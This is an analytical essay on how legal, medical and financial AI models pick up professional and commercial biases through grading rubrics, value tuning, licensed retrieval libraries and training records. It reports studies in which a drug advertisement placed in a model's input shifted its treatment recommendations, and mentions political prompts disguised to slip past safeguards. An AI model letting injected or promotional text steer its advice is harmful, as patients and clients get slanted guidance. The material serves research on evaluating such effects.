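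Chen and colleagues give commercial naivety as an example of a failing that fluent writing should not be able to hide. A client would see it much the same way, because a well-written contract that loses the client money is a bad contract. But whether a clause is naive depends on which party's interests it is judged by. A lawyer who usually acts for landlords might give 1 to a clause that cuts the rent after three days, and a tenant's lawyer might give it 7. If the other three scores are 7, the result is 4.3 with the landlords' lawyer and 7 with the tenant's.

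Some failures override the calculated score. If a user asks for a lease and the model writes a memo about leases, the score is 0 however good the memo is. The rubrics mostly don't grade correctness, because a judge that can't look anything up can't reliably tell whether a statement of law is true. Other parts of the training cover correctness by checking citations and supplied documents.

During training, the smaller Thomson model's score for general legal reasoning rose from about 0.87 to 0.94. Its drafting score rose and then fell part of the way back, and its score for transactional work levelled off early. The model was being trained to satisfy the same kind of judge that gave these scores, so they are stronger evidence that it learned the rubric than that its legal work improved.

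The team also tested whether the judges were consistent by having a judge score the same answers repeatedly and comparing the variation between repeats with the variation between answers. If the repeats varied too much, the team rejected that set-up. This was much cheaper than asking experts to recheck a judge after every change, although Chen and colleagues stress that it can't replace the experts. A judge that always slightly preferred landlords' wording would pass, because its preference would be consistent.

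### Which experts, and how they come to agree

The experts who wrote the legal and tax research questions used to test Thomson typically had more than ten years' experience. In a blind comparison of whole systems, 35 attorney editors graded the answers. About ten were senior and about eight were recent graduates. Most had worked in American law, and a few came from Scotland, Canada or elsewhere. The lawyers who write Practical Law's guidance are also called attorney-editors, so people who do this kind of work professionally helped judge the model. They know the law and can recognise a poor draft, but they also share an employer's house style.

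Chen and colleagues recommend a procedure for getting experts to agree. Experts from the right speciality first grade a small set of difficult examples on their own. They then discuss their differences, and the project team revises the instructions before the main round. After that round, the experts discuss only the disputed examples, and a neutral expert settles any deadlock. The team drafts the instructions with a language model and checks them for common flaws, such as undefined terms or unconscious bias. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis that found at least one such flaw in 77% of the grading instructions from major language-technology conferences.

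This procedure is good at removing disagreements caused by careless reading or vague instructions, but it can also remove real disagreements within the profession. Matching by speciality doesn't guarantee that both sides are represented, because a lawyer who acts for landlords and one who acts for tenants are both property lawyers. If both are present and disagree about the air-conditioning clause, a neutral expert will pick one answer or a compromise, and the model will learn only that result. High agreement after discussion is therefore weak evidence that lawyers in general agree. The scores from before the discussion would be more informative, and a developer could keep both answers and label each with its side.

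The team also asked experts which quality most affected their overall impression of 72 research reports from four models, and used their answers to set the weights in its overall research score. Completeness got roughly 40%, factual support 35%, relevance 20% and coherence 5%. The team gave understandability and conciseness no weight because it considered them too subjective and dependent on the reader. The experts regularly complained that the reports were too wordy, but this was rarely their main concern. Tenants might have chosen quite different weights, since a complete report is of little use to them if they can't follow it.

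Splitting a grade into specific criteria brings judge models' grades closer to those of experts. In one test on legal questions, a judge that gave a single overall score had a correlation of 0.35 with the grades of four legal experts. A judge that checked the answer against criteria drawn from a reference answer reached 0.78. Software extracted the criteria, and experts who reviewed them wanted to revise about 12%. However, four people are a small sample of a profession, and the criteria can contain only what whoever wrote the reference answer thought to include.

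### The owner's layer of values

Thomson Reuters changed Qwen's political values before teaching it any law. Working with Imperial College London, the company compared the model's internal activity on politically sensitive and neutral questions, found the direction that separated the two, and weakened it in the model's parameters. The company then gave the model a short round of preference training, in which the preferred answers reflected the Public AI Constitution, an openly developed statement of principles for AI that anyone may use and modify. This produced Snowdon, the model from which the company later made Thomson.

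Qwen scored 51.5 out of 100 for political neutrality, Snowdon 85.3 and Thomson 97.3. Snowdon took about 210 GPU hours, compared with almost 88,000 for the later training of Thomson. An owner can evidently change how a model talks about politics for very little money.

Another test in the same report gave more mixed results. It used 450 political prompts, many of them disguised to get past a model's safeguards. With reasoning switched on, Qwen passed 97.8% of them, Snowdon 72.4% and Thomson 93.8%. By this measure, the re-alignment made the model worse at handling politics, and later training reversed most of the decline. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check this test's automated grades against human judgement. The two tests may also reward different things, such as openly discussing a contested subject or declining to take a position on it, so the neutrality score of 97.3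 reflects only one definition of neutrality.

It is less clear whether the constitution affects professional norms. It could have, because experts revised answers on many subjects, including law and medicine, to fit it. But the machine-written examples and a later stage of reinforcement learning concentrated on politically sensitive topics. For the later stage, experts collected contested issues from more than 100 countries, including Turkey's withdrawal from the Istanbul Convention, a treaty on violence against women. The model was not supposed to refuse to discuss the withdrawal, campaign for a side or use words like "barbaric".

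Those rules give little guidance on drafting a lease. Applied literally, a ban on taking sides might lead the model to offer one clause that favours the landlord and another that favours the tenant. That would be a good response to someone who hadn't said which they were, but a poor one to the landlord's lawyer, who has a duty to take the client's side. A model could score 100 for political neutrality and still give every tenant a clause that favours the landlord. Tests against codes of ethics come closer than any measure of political lean to assessing whether a model follows professional norms.

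The public has had more say over the political layer than over the professional one. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes how the company asked about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, to help choose rules for a chatbot. They could vote on existing rules or add their own. This method could also be applied to professional norms. For example, a developer could ask tenants whether a legal assistant should always check which side the user is on before it drafts, and put the answer in the rubric.

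Some critics doubt that a company's document should settle such questions. The law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* objects that the more thorough an AI company's constitution is, the more it seems to resolve matters that the public should still be debating. The Working Group on AI Constitutionalism, in a research agenda published by Lawfare, treats the choice of a model's values as one way a few people control systems that billions use. Both discuss general chatbots, but the argument also applies to rubrics. If a company keeps its rubrics private, tenants can't object to the criteria in them, whereas critics can dispute a published constitution.

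### HealthBench, an open set of rubrics

In May 2025, Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published *HealthBench*, a large public set of medical rubrics. It contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, which 262 physicians helped to write. The physicians had practised in 60 countries and covered 26 specialities, a much wider group than the 35 attorney editors who compared systems for Thomson Reuters.

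Each criterion in HealthBench is worth between −10 and 10 points. A judge model decides which criteria an answer meets, adds up the points and divides by the highest possible total. Suppose the positive criteria are worth 30 points, and an answer earns 25 of them but also includes bad advice worth −8. It scores 17 out of 30, or 0.57. A geometric mean lets one low score pull down the whole result, whereas under a points system the physician who writes the criterion decides how many points to deduct for each failing, and readers can see and dispute that decision.

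About 39% of the criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy and only 8% the quality of communication. These priorities resemble those of the legal experts who graded research reports for Thomson Reuters, and may help explain why physicians who wrote answers without AI scored lower than the models. A doctor replying to a patient tends to mention the two or three things that matter most, while a rubric with ten or more criteria rewards mentioning everything.

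The HealthBench team checked the judge, GPT-4.1, by comparing its decisions with those of physicians on a smaller set of 34 criteria that physicians had agreed were important. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 on a measure of agreement where guessing would give about 0.5, and it scored higher than the average physician on five of the test's seven themes. The judge therefore agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, though that agreement was far from perfect.

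*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examined why physicians graded answers differently. They mostly agreed on clearly good or bad answers and split over borderline ones. Disagreement was also more common when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous. About 82% of the variation was specific to the individual case and unexplained by the data, while only 2.4% was explained by which physician was grading. Replacing some of these physicians with similar ones would therefore have changed the average result very little. The study can't show what would happen with graders who weren't physicians, because it included none.

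Patients did not write or grade the criteria, although many of the conversations are with people who present themselves as patients. At least three physicians write and settle each rubric in OpenAI's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), which should make the criteria more reliable. But this benchmark covers tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot in their own work, such as writing up notes, so patients are even less involved.

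### Patients and clients as graders

A few researchers have asked the people professionals serve which answers they prefer. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025), Cavalier and colleagues at Duke University showed more than 1,400 patients replies to the kinds of messages people send their doctors. The patients slightly preferred the replies written by AI, which were longer and more sympathetic, but were a little less satisfied if they were told that AI had written them. A physician's rubric for the same messages would probably not have covered whether the reply disclosed the use of AI.

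Schneiders and colleagues (2025) reported a similar study of legal advice in *Objection Overruled!*, with 288 people across three experiments. When participants did not know who had written the advice, they were more willing to act on ChatGPT's than on a lawyer's. This is worrying for anyone who wants to use clients as the only graders, because willingness to act on advice measures how convincing it is, and most lay people cannot check whether it is correct. A model trained only on their preferences could become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

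Expert grading has the opposite weakness, because experts judge the written answer and never see what a layperson does with it. Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them to work out what might be wrong and where to seek help. When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than people who used whatever they normally would at home. Participants often left out important details and didn't always pick up on the right suggestion when the model made it. The models tested are now old, but a physician grading only a model's direct answers would still miss this kind of problem.

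The two kinds of grader could score different criteria in one rubric. Lawyers would judge whether the air-conditioning clause is valid and what it costs each side. Tenants would judge whether the model asked who they were and whether its answer made clear to them if they still had to pay the rent. With a geometric mean, a 1 from the tenants would count as much as a 1 from the lawyers.

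## How a licensed library shapes answers without any training

A retrieval system can give an answer a professional slant at any step between the question and the citation.

### From question to citation

Chen and colleagues describe one such system in detail. They use it for long research reports, and simpler products skip some of the steps:

1. A planner model divides the question into topics, typically three to five.
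2. For each topic, a researcher model searches the library and opens documents, up to a fixed limit.
3. Another model condenses any long document to what matters for the topic and keeps the citations.
4. The planner reviews the combined findings and either orders more searches to fill gaps or stops.
5. A reporter model, which cannot search, writes the answer and cites a document for each claim.

Suppose a tenant asks how much rent is due while the office's air conditioning is out. The planner might choose the wording of the lease, the general rule on rent and the landlord's duty to repair as topics, and leave out the tenant's right to end the lease. The researchers would not notice the gap, because none of them sees the others' topics or findings. The planner could add the missing topic when it reviews the findings, but it might overlook it again.

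Someone has to decide which documents come first in the search results. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses a library of about 40,000 documents in three tiers. Current guidelines and regulators' safety documents are at the top, followed by professional consensus statements, then textbooks and institutions' own procedures. The team chose this order and says it is not a validated grading system.

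A library can hold commercial documents alongside medical ones. *ClinGuard* (2026), a design for clinical software, can draw on guideline libraries, databases of insurers' policies and a hospital's local procedures. It converts everything to one format and records each item's origin and strength. Without that record, an insurer's rule about which drug it will pay for could look like a recommendation about which drug works best.

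The documents Thomson searches often exceed 50,000 tokens, so condensing removes most of the text. A condensing model would probably keep Westlaw's headnotes, because they are short and make sense on their own, and cut the judge's account of how hot the office got.

Slight preferences at each step can compound into a large one. Suppose a note for landlords has a 90% chance of getting through each of four steps (ranking, selection, condensing and writing), and a note for tenants has an 80% chance. If the steps are independent, the landlords' note reaches the answer 66% of the time and the tenants' note 41%. The reader sees citations only for the notes that got through.

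### Thomson's library against web search

In the comparison that 35 attorney editors graded, Thomson had access to legal databases and Reuters news, while three GPT models and two Claude models could search the web. The editors wrote 2,009 legal questions and 1,026 general ones, based on how they would use AI at work. For each question, they saw Thomson's answer beside one from a randomly chosen GPT or Claude model, without knowing which was which.

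On legal questions, the raters preferred Thomson in 54% to 64% of comparisons, depending on the rival, and preferred the rival in 26% to 33%. They also scored each answer separately on several qualities, with 100 points for "yes", 50 for "somewhat" and 0 for "no". Thomson's margins over the five rivals fell in these ranges:

| Quality | Legal questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +5.1 to +9.5 | −3.1 to +2.5 |
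| Usefulness | +5.7 to +9.1 | −9.3 to +1.1 |
| Clarity | +1.1 to +5.5 | −1.5 to +11.0 |
| Relevance | +0.3 to +1.1 | −4.7 to −0.3 |
| Legal soundness | −1.2 to +2.4 | not rated |

The answers may have been about equally sound because the rivals could find statutes and many court opinions on the open web. A publisher's practice notes, which list what a lawyer should consider, would do more to make an answer complete.

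Chen and colleagues do not say who recruited the raters, but the raters' job title suggests that at least some worked for Thomson Reuters. The raters did not know which answer came from Thomson, but they may have preferred answers that resembled the guidance they write.

To see how much the library contributed, the team compared the full system with a version of Thomson that had only the news search. On legal questions, raters preferred the full system 57% of the time and the reduced one 24%, a gap about as wide as that between Thomson and its rivals. On general questions, they slightly preferred the reduced version, by 39% to 32%, so the legal additions may have made answers to them worse. The full system also had more detailed instructions, so the library may not explain the whole difference.

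Another test in the same report gave every model the same research tools. On long legal research reports, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.8 out of 100, Thomson 88.9 and Thomson's base model, Qwen, 87.3. Opus 4.8 was slightly ahead of Thomson here, but it lost clearly in the blind comparison. The tasks and grading differed, but the two results suggest that Thomson's advantage with lawyers came more from its library than from its training. A blind comparison with both models connected to the legal databases would settle the question.

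### Whose guidelines a clinical tool cites

OpenEvidence, a chatbot for doctors, labels some of its references as highly relevant, from a top journal or new research, according to the company's *Why Was This Source Cited?* The "top journal" label reflects the medical profession's own idea of prestige, and OpenEvidence has content agreements with two of the most prestigious journals. None of the labels indicates whether a source suits the patient's country.

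For *Promise or Precaution* (2026), Benjamin, Masters and colleagues tested this in June and July 2025. Eleven clinicians in the United States, Canada, Uruguay, Kenya, Taiwan and Oman gave OpenEvidence ten standard cases, such as chest pain in a 70-year-old man with diabetes. They stated their hospital and country in each query and rated only answers within their own speciality.

In 88% of the ratings, the answer was completely or almost entirely accurate. But most references came from the United States and none from the Global South, even when the query came from Kenya. The Canadian answer on chest pain did not cite the Canadian Cardiovascular Society's guidelines. The list of possible causes for a feverish child in Kenya left out malaria. A Kenyan doctor would think of malaria anyway, but doctors use such a tool partly to catch what they might have missed.

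The American raters also found the treatment plans slightly better aligned with guidelines. This evidence is weak because there were only three American raters, four of the other eight worked in Taiwan, and all the raters co-wrote the study. The missing references are stronger evidence because Benjamin and colleagues published the answers, so anyone can check them. The study cannot show whether the library lacked local sources or the search ranked them too low. A developer would fix missing sources with new licences and low ranking by changing how the search ranks sources.

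*Evidence-Grounded Subspecialty Reasoning* (2026) tested MIRROR, a system that answers from a curated library on hormonal disorders. On 73 treatment questions, 63 answers (86.3%) matched the relevant medical society's guideline. A reviewer who had not worked on MIRROR checked the citations for 60 randomly chosen questions and found them all accurate, though with a sample that small, the true error rate could be as high as about 5%. Good citations did not guarantee the answer that the profession recommends, since ten treatment answers departed from the guideline.

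Guidelines themselves contain a good deal of convention. *Battle of the Bots* tested 15 AI tools on 126 questions about bone and joint infections, and OpenEvidence and Microsoft Copilot did best. When asked about the risk of infection after a fracture, most of the tools chose familiar conditions such as diabetes instead of the guideline's answer, smoking. The experts behind the guideline had agreed unanimously on smoking, but the evidence was weak. A tool that answered "smoking" would have matched the profession's opinion, which is useful to know but not necessarily correct.

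### Two studies with opposite results

Findings are mixed on whether a specialised clinical tool beats a general model with web access. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 American doctors compare answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 without knowing which was which. Each tool's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. OpenEvidence scored 24.7 for accuracy and got its highest score, 38.8, for the quality of its sources.

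Those figures come from doctors who saw no citations and had to judge the sources from the text alone. Among doctors who did see citations, OpenEvidence's score for source quality rose to 59.3, though they may have recognised the tool from its citation style. OpenEvidence also supplied the questions, which came from its own users, and recruited and paid the doctors. It emailed 12,000 doctors, and about 1% completed the survey. No author of the study is affiliated with the company, and Feng analysed the results without knowing which tool was which. On questions from HealthBench, OpenEvidence still came first, but its accuracy score fell to 14.1.

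Earlier in June 2026, researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had published the opposite result. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that general models beat both OpenEvidence and UpToDate's AI, including on 100 questions based on real doctors' queries. OpenEvidence accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest, because they had asked for access to its system for a competing product and been refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that they stood by the study and had disclosed their relevant interests.

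According to Feng and colleagues, the NYU questions came from a version of ChatGPT for organisations, so in both studies the questions came from users of the kind of tool that did better. Doctors may well take different problems to each kind of tool. Adam Rodman, a doctor whom Spichak interviewed, looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model. A curated library probably helps more with the first kind of question, whose answer is often in a document.

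### An advertisement in the model's input

A single passage can change a model's answer. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which researchers gave 12 general models 33 cases written by doctors. A clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of responses that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%.

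*ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), an article in French about the study, reports that the models chose among four drugs. The advertisement, placed just before the case, described one of the drugs but didn't ask the model to recommend it. The share of responses choosing that drug rose by more than 20 points for the Gemini models, while the three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect. Only 29.9% of responses mentioned the advertisement.

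The advertisement changed which acceptable treatment models recommended, but did not lead them to recommend unsuitable ones. Their answers still agreed with guidelines, so a test that checked only this would have missed the effect.

This simulation did not test OpenEvidence. An advertisement that appears only beside an answer could not have the same effect, because the model never reads it. But retrieved passages do enter the model's input, as the advertisement in the simulation did. They may include reports of trials that drug companies paid for, and unlike that advertisement, they need not be labelled as company-funded.

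### The case for a curated library, and against it

Curated libraries make answers easier to trace. In the medical test with three tiers, each medical claim in the scoring criteria links to a record of its source's publisher, version, region and exact passage. When a guideline changes, the team can find and recheck every criterion that depends on it. A model that answers from memory provides no such record. A closed library also makes invented citations easier to catch, because software can check whether each cited document exists. Legal research tools with such libraries still make errors, however.

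A real citation can still mislead. *OpenEvidence* (2026), another article in French, summarises a study in JAMA of 271 million questions that American clinicians asked the chatbot. Depending on the speciality, between 35% and 88% of the questions fell outside the doctor's own field, where the doctor is less able to judge the answer. An editorial published with the study warned that a reference does not guarantee that the tool interpreted it correctly or that it applies to the patient. (Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and JAMA's publisher licenses content to it.)

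The main objection to a curated library is that it narrows the range of authorities. AusDoc's *JAMA and NEJM back $1.5 billion AI ‘that cannot hallucinate’* reports an expert's concern that relying on two groups of journals could create new biases. Sacra's *OpenEvidence's licensed journal moat* reports that a later agreement with the publisher Wiley added more than 400 journals and gave Wiley an equity stake. The agreement broadens the library, but a publisher that owns part of the tool would benefit as both publisher and shareholder when doctors rely on its articles.

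Open Pharma's *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual* asks whether licensing agreements determine which research the tool summarises, and whether the tool undervalues studies of how treatments work in everyday practice by ranking guidelines and large trials first. Drug companies publish many such studies, so they have an interest in the answer, but a ranking that suits most questions could well hide the only evidence that applies to an unusual patient.

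Traceability also helps only people who have access to the tool. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* quotes Michelle Kraft, a medical librarian who assesses sources professionally. She could not use OpenEvidence, and so could not assess its sources, because she lacked the identification number that American clinicians have.

### Removing a source

A slant in a library is easier to correct than a habit the model learned in training. If a publisher has too few notes for tenants, it can add more or change the ranking, and the next answer can reflect the change. *ClinGuard*'s design makes such changes easier still, because a hospital can swap its guideline library without rebuilding the rest of the system.

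A library can still influence a model after being disconnected. Chen and colleagues trained Thomson to do research with legal databases, so the model would keep any search patterns it had learned from them. Their training system also stored copies of retrieved documents for reuse, and a developer who lost a licence might have to find and delete such copies.

Because a licensed library is easy to change, users and researchers also may not know when it has changed. A doctor could ask the same question twice in a week and get different advice because a contract had expired in between. OpenEvidence had no version number when Feng and colleagues tested it, so they could identify what they had tested only by the date, 15 June 2026.

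## Which biases of professional records appear in models

A biased answer from a domain model can come from the base model, the professional corpus, the graders or the prompt, including any retrieved text. Suppose a legal assistant gives tenants the landlord's air-conditioning clause 70% of the time. The base model might have done so 45% of the time, before continued pre-training on leases raised the figure to 60%, preference training lowered it to 50%, and retrieval from a library that ranks landlords' templates first raised it to 70%. Someone who tested only the finished assistant might well attribute all of the bias to the leases, although they added 15 percentage points.

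A researcher has to ask a domain model and its base model the same questions to isolate the effect of the professional corpus, ideally with retrieval off and before any preference training. Most studies of bias test only general models, which are trained on medical and financial text among other material, so they can show that a bias exists but not that professional records caused it. Two studies that do compare a domain model with its base model concern emergency triage and medical jargon.

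### Doubt and race in clinical notes

Doctors sometimes write that a patient "claims" or "insists" that something hurts, which suggests that they don't believe the patient. In *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025) searched for such words in 13 million notes about 1.5 million patients, written between 2016 and 2023 at one American health system. They also searched for descriptions of patients as good or poor "historians", meaning people who can or can't give a reliable account of their illness.

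After adjustment for factors such as age, insurance, mental illness and hospital department, the odds that a note undermined the patient's credibility were 29% higher for Black patients than for White patients, 15% lower for Asian patients and about the same for Hispanic patients. However, notes about Black patients were less likely to mention drug-seeking.

Only 0.82% of the notes contained such words, so at most about 7% of patients had such a note in their file. Beach and colleagues think the problem is larger because they did not count subtler signs of doubt, such as putting a patient's words in quotation marks. Their study examined only the records and did not test any model's answers.

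Deleting every mention of race from clinical notes is not enough to keep a model from learning racial patterns, as Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Write It Like You See It*. They removed such mentions from nursing notes on about 58,000 patients at two hospitals, then trained models to distinguish Black patients from White ones. Given the notes of one Black and one White patient, the best model could tell which was which 83% of the time at one hospital and 78% at the other. Forty-two doctors who read ten of the notes identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time.

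Some of the clues were medical, such as sickle cell disease, which is more common in Black patients. Others were harder to justify. Notes about White patients mentioned bruising and redness more often, possibly because nurses miss these signs on darker skin. Among married women, the notes mentioned a husband for 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients.

Adam and colleagues then simulated a biased treatment decision for 4,028 of the patients and trained a simple model on it, using notes that omitted race. When eligible Black patients had received the treatment 30 percentage points less often than eligible White patients, the gap in the model's recommendations was nearly 10 points, about a third as large. The team trained the model from scratch, so its bias could only have come from the training data, and no comparison with a base model was needed. A large language model already has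 tendencies from earlier training, so it might not reproduce the same share of the bias.

ClinicalBERT, an older medical model, shows why the base model matters. Its developers took BERT, a general language model, and trained it further on hospital notes. In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan (2026) compared ClinicalBERT's predictions with word counts in those notes. "Refused" appeared about twice as often in notes about Black patients as in notes about White patients, yet the model gave the word a lower probability when a sentence described a Black woman.

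Of the 32 significant differences, 21 went in the opposite direction to the notes. Soetan concludes that the model generated most of the bias itself, but the study did not test BERT, so the bias could also have come from BERT's general training text. The exact share is unreliable because the word counts are small and the paper elsewhere reports 17 significant findings rather than 32.

### Changing only who the patient is

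A more direct way to test for bias is to give a model the same case several times and change only the description of the patient. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, gave nine general models 500 machine-written emergency cases, presenting each case with 23 different patient identities and once with none. The largest differences concerned mental health. GPT-4o was 73.3% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment for a homeless patient than for the same patient with no stated identity. Differences in the urgency the models assigned were around 3% and significant in only two models.

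The final version, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, covered 1,000 cases in 32 variations and more than 1.7 million answers. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients.

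These results only partly match the bias in medical care. American doctors have long undertreated Black patients' pain, so a model that copied them would probably take Black patients less seriously. But these models treated some Black patients' cases as more urgent. The study has no base comparison. The preference for scanning rich patients could come from medical records, from other writing about health care, or from the assumption that they can pay.

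Later tests of general models, also without a base comparison, found similar variation. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) found GPT-5 no better than GPT-4o in this respect. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* found that the answers of three Chinese models varied with sex, ethnicity, income and insurance, in patterns that depended on the model and the task. Qwen's answers, for example, rated women as needing less pain medication.

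The clearest null result also concerns pain. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 general models in 24 configurations, again without a base comparison. The models rated pain and made decisions about opioids in six cases drafted by the researchers with an AI model's help and 50 written by clinicians. The patients were of four races and two sexes, and half the tests indicated race and sex only through a name. After correction for the number of tests, none of the 1,386 comparisons for these models showed a significant difference. An earlier study that used the clinicians' cases had found significant differences in GPT-2 and GPT-3.

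Pain ratings differed by less than one point on a scale of 0 to 10, which is too little to matter. The opioid results are less reassuring, because the first part of the study, on four models, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered much more than the patient. The White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

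Some reported biases may also be random variation. Young and Matthews cite a study in which a clinical AI agent chose a different action in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs. If 9% of such an agent's decisions change when a researcher changes the patient's race, the change of race may not have caused any of them.

### A doubtful sentence in the prompt

A model's answers can change with the way a doctor wrote about a patient, even if they don't change with the patient's stated race. For *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), Huang, Zhou and colleagues wrote neutral cases about sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, then changed some of the wording but kept the vital signs and laboratory results the same. For example, a patient who "still has 10/10 pain" became one who "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'".

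All nine models, which were general-purpose, tended to recommend less intensive care when the case contained such language. A single sentence had a significant effect, and more sentences increased it. Expressions of doubt affected the recommendations more than blame or insults did, and wording mattered far more than the patient's name, age, gender or race. Longer reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it. Asking the model to first rewrite the case in neutral language helped less.

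Huang and colleagues didn't compare the models with a base model, but they changed only the prompt, so the prompt was the immediate source of the bias. Their experiment can't show why the models were susceptible. The models may have learned from medical records that doctors do less for patients they doubt, or simply taken the doctor's doubt as evidence about the patient.

Beach and colleagues found words expressing doubt about the patient more often in notes about Black patients. A clinical assistant that reads such notes could recommend less care for Black patients on average, even if it passes every test that changes only the stated race. The average effect may be small, since fewer than one note in a hundred contains these words. But if a patient's file contains them, they could affect the assistant's answer to every later question about that patient.

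### A medical model beside its base

In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, with a version they had fine-tuned to assign children in an emergency department to one of five levels of urgency. They trained this version on about 117,000 machine-written case summaries, labelled with the levels nurses had assigned, and 245 handbook cases.

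They then gave both versions 352 real cases, first as they were and then with one added phrase about the patient or the department. The prompt told the models to ignore details such as race, insurance and crowding. The figures show how often each phrase changed the urgency level:

| Added phrase | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all the phrases | 16.0% | 5.3% |
| White | 15.9% | 4.8% |
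| Non-Hispanic Black | 19.0% | 4.3% |
| Needs an interpreter | 25.9% | 5.4% |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 18.2% | 4.3% |
| Busy night or weekend | 15.3% | 13.4% |
| Having a seizure on arrival (should change the level) | 85.8% | 100% |

Training on a hospital's data made the model much less sensitive to who the patient was. The fine-tuned model also reacted more reliably than the base model to a seizure, so it had not simply learned to ignore added text. However, it lowered the urgency in 10.5% of cases involving a busy night or weekend, compared with 7.1% for the base model, so training seems to have made that error more common.

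The improvement may have come from practice at triage rather than from fairness in the nurses' decisions. A model that has learned which symptoms determine the triage level has less need for other information. The test also could not detect bias in the case descriptions, because their wording was the same in every version. Results were similar on 245 handbook cases, but the model may have been trained on those cases.

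Aljohani and colleagues also tested medical models from other developers. MedGemma-27B-Text, from Google, changed its answer after 72% of the demographic phrases, and MedLLaMA2-7B after 11%. GPT-OSS-120B, a general model, did so after 53%. Medical training therefore doesn't have one predictable effect on this kind of bias. The study didn't include the base models that these medical models were built on, so there is no way to tell how much the training contributed in each case.

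Keng and Sun's jargon study compares a medical model with its general base model on a convention. The same parts of the network influenced whether each model labelled a word as jargon, but fine-tuning had given more weight to those that favoured the answer "jargon". This led the medical model to label ordinary words as jargon, and reducing the weight brought it level with the base model. Further training apparently amplified a tendency that the base model already had. A bias could grow in the same way, in which case the base model and the corpus would both be partly responsible.

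### Analysts' optimism and models' preferences

Sell-side analysts work for brokers and banks, which send the analysts' reports to clients. Brad Barber and colleagues found that in mid-2000, about 74% of these analysts' ratings were "buy" and 2% were "sell". By mid-2003, after new rules on conflicts of interest, about 42% were "buy" and 17% were "sell". In a 1998 study, Hsiou-wei Lin and Maureen McNichols found that analysts whose bank had managed a company's share issue recommended the company more favourably than other analysts did.

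Scott Richardson and colleagues reported in 2004 that analysts' earnings forecasts tend to be too high at the start of the year and slightly too low by the end, which lets companies announce earnings that beat the forecasts. A model trained on analysts' reports could therefore learn optimism or mild pessimism, depending on how long before the results the analysts wrote them.

Models given company filings have not simply reproduced the optimism. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) compares models' earnings forecasts with those of analysts, but does not compare a financial model with its base model. On average, the models' direct forecasts fell at the 43rd percentile of analysts' forecasts. They were below every analyst's forecast 35% of the time and above every analyst's forecast 24% of the time. The strongest models beat the median analyst only 40% to 43% of the time. In another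 set-up, the models' forecasts became more like analysts' and less accurate.

General models are often optimistic about other things, however. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2024) reports that ChatGPT overestimated stock returns. *OptimismBench* (2026) found that 14 of 16 models leaned towards good outcomes when estimating probabilities. The two exceptions, both from Anthropic, leaned the other way.

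*OptimismBench* also compares models before and after alignment training, which isolates the effect of that training rather than that of a professional corpus. Alignment reduced the bias in all five Qwen pairs and increased optimism in all four Llama pairs. If a financial assistant built on Llama gives overly optimistic assessments of a company, its developer should check Llama's alignment training before attributing the problem to analysts' writing in the training data.

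Models may also have opinions about particular kinds of company. For *Your AI, Not Your View*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave six general models equally strong arguments for buying and selling each of 427 large American stocks. They asked for a decision ten times per stock and scored how one-sided the decisions were:

preference = |buy decisions − sell decisions| ÷ 10

A score of 1 means that the model always made the same choice, and 0 means an even split. The formula ignores the sign, so a model that always said "sell" would also score 1. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.86 for the largest quarter of companies and 0.67 for the smallest. The difference for GPT-4.1, 0.43 against 0.40, was not significant. The scores show that models choose more consistently when the company is large, probably because they were trained on more text about large companies. They don't show a preference for large companies,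 which is how Lee and colleagues describe the pattern in most of the models.

Sector also affected the results, though no sector scored highest for every model. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.96 for energy and 0.75 for makers of everyday goods, while the differences between sectors for GPT-4.1 and Mistral were not significant. Most models were also biased towards contrarian arguments, which bet against the recent trend. One would expect the opposite from analysts' reports, since 2004 research by Narasimhan Jegadeesh and colleagues found that analysts tend to recommend stocks that have recently done well.

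*Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) reports that models also favour particular investment products, most strongly when they recommend stocks. Neither this result nor Lee and colleagues' comes from comparing a financial model with its base model. The simplest explanation for both is fame, and famous companies appear often in newspapers as well as in analysts' reports.

### Landlords, employers and prosecutors

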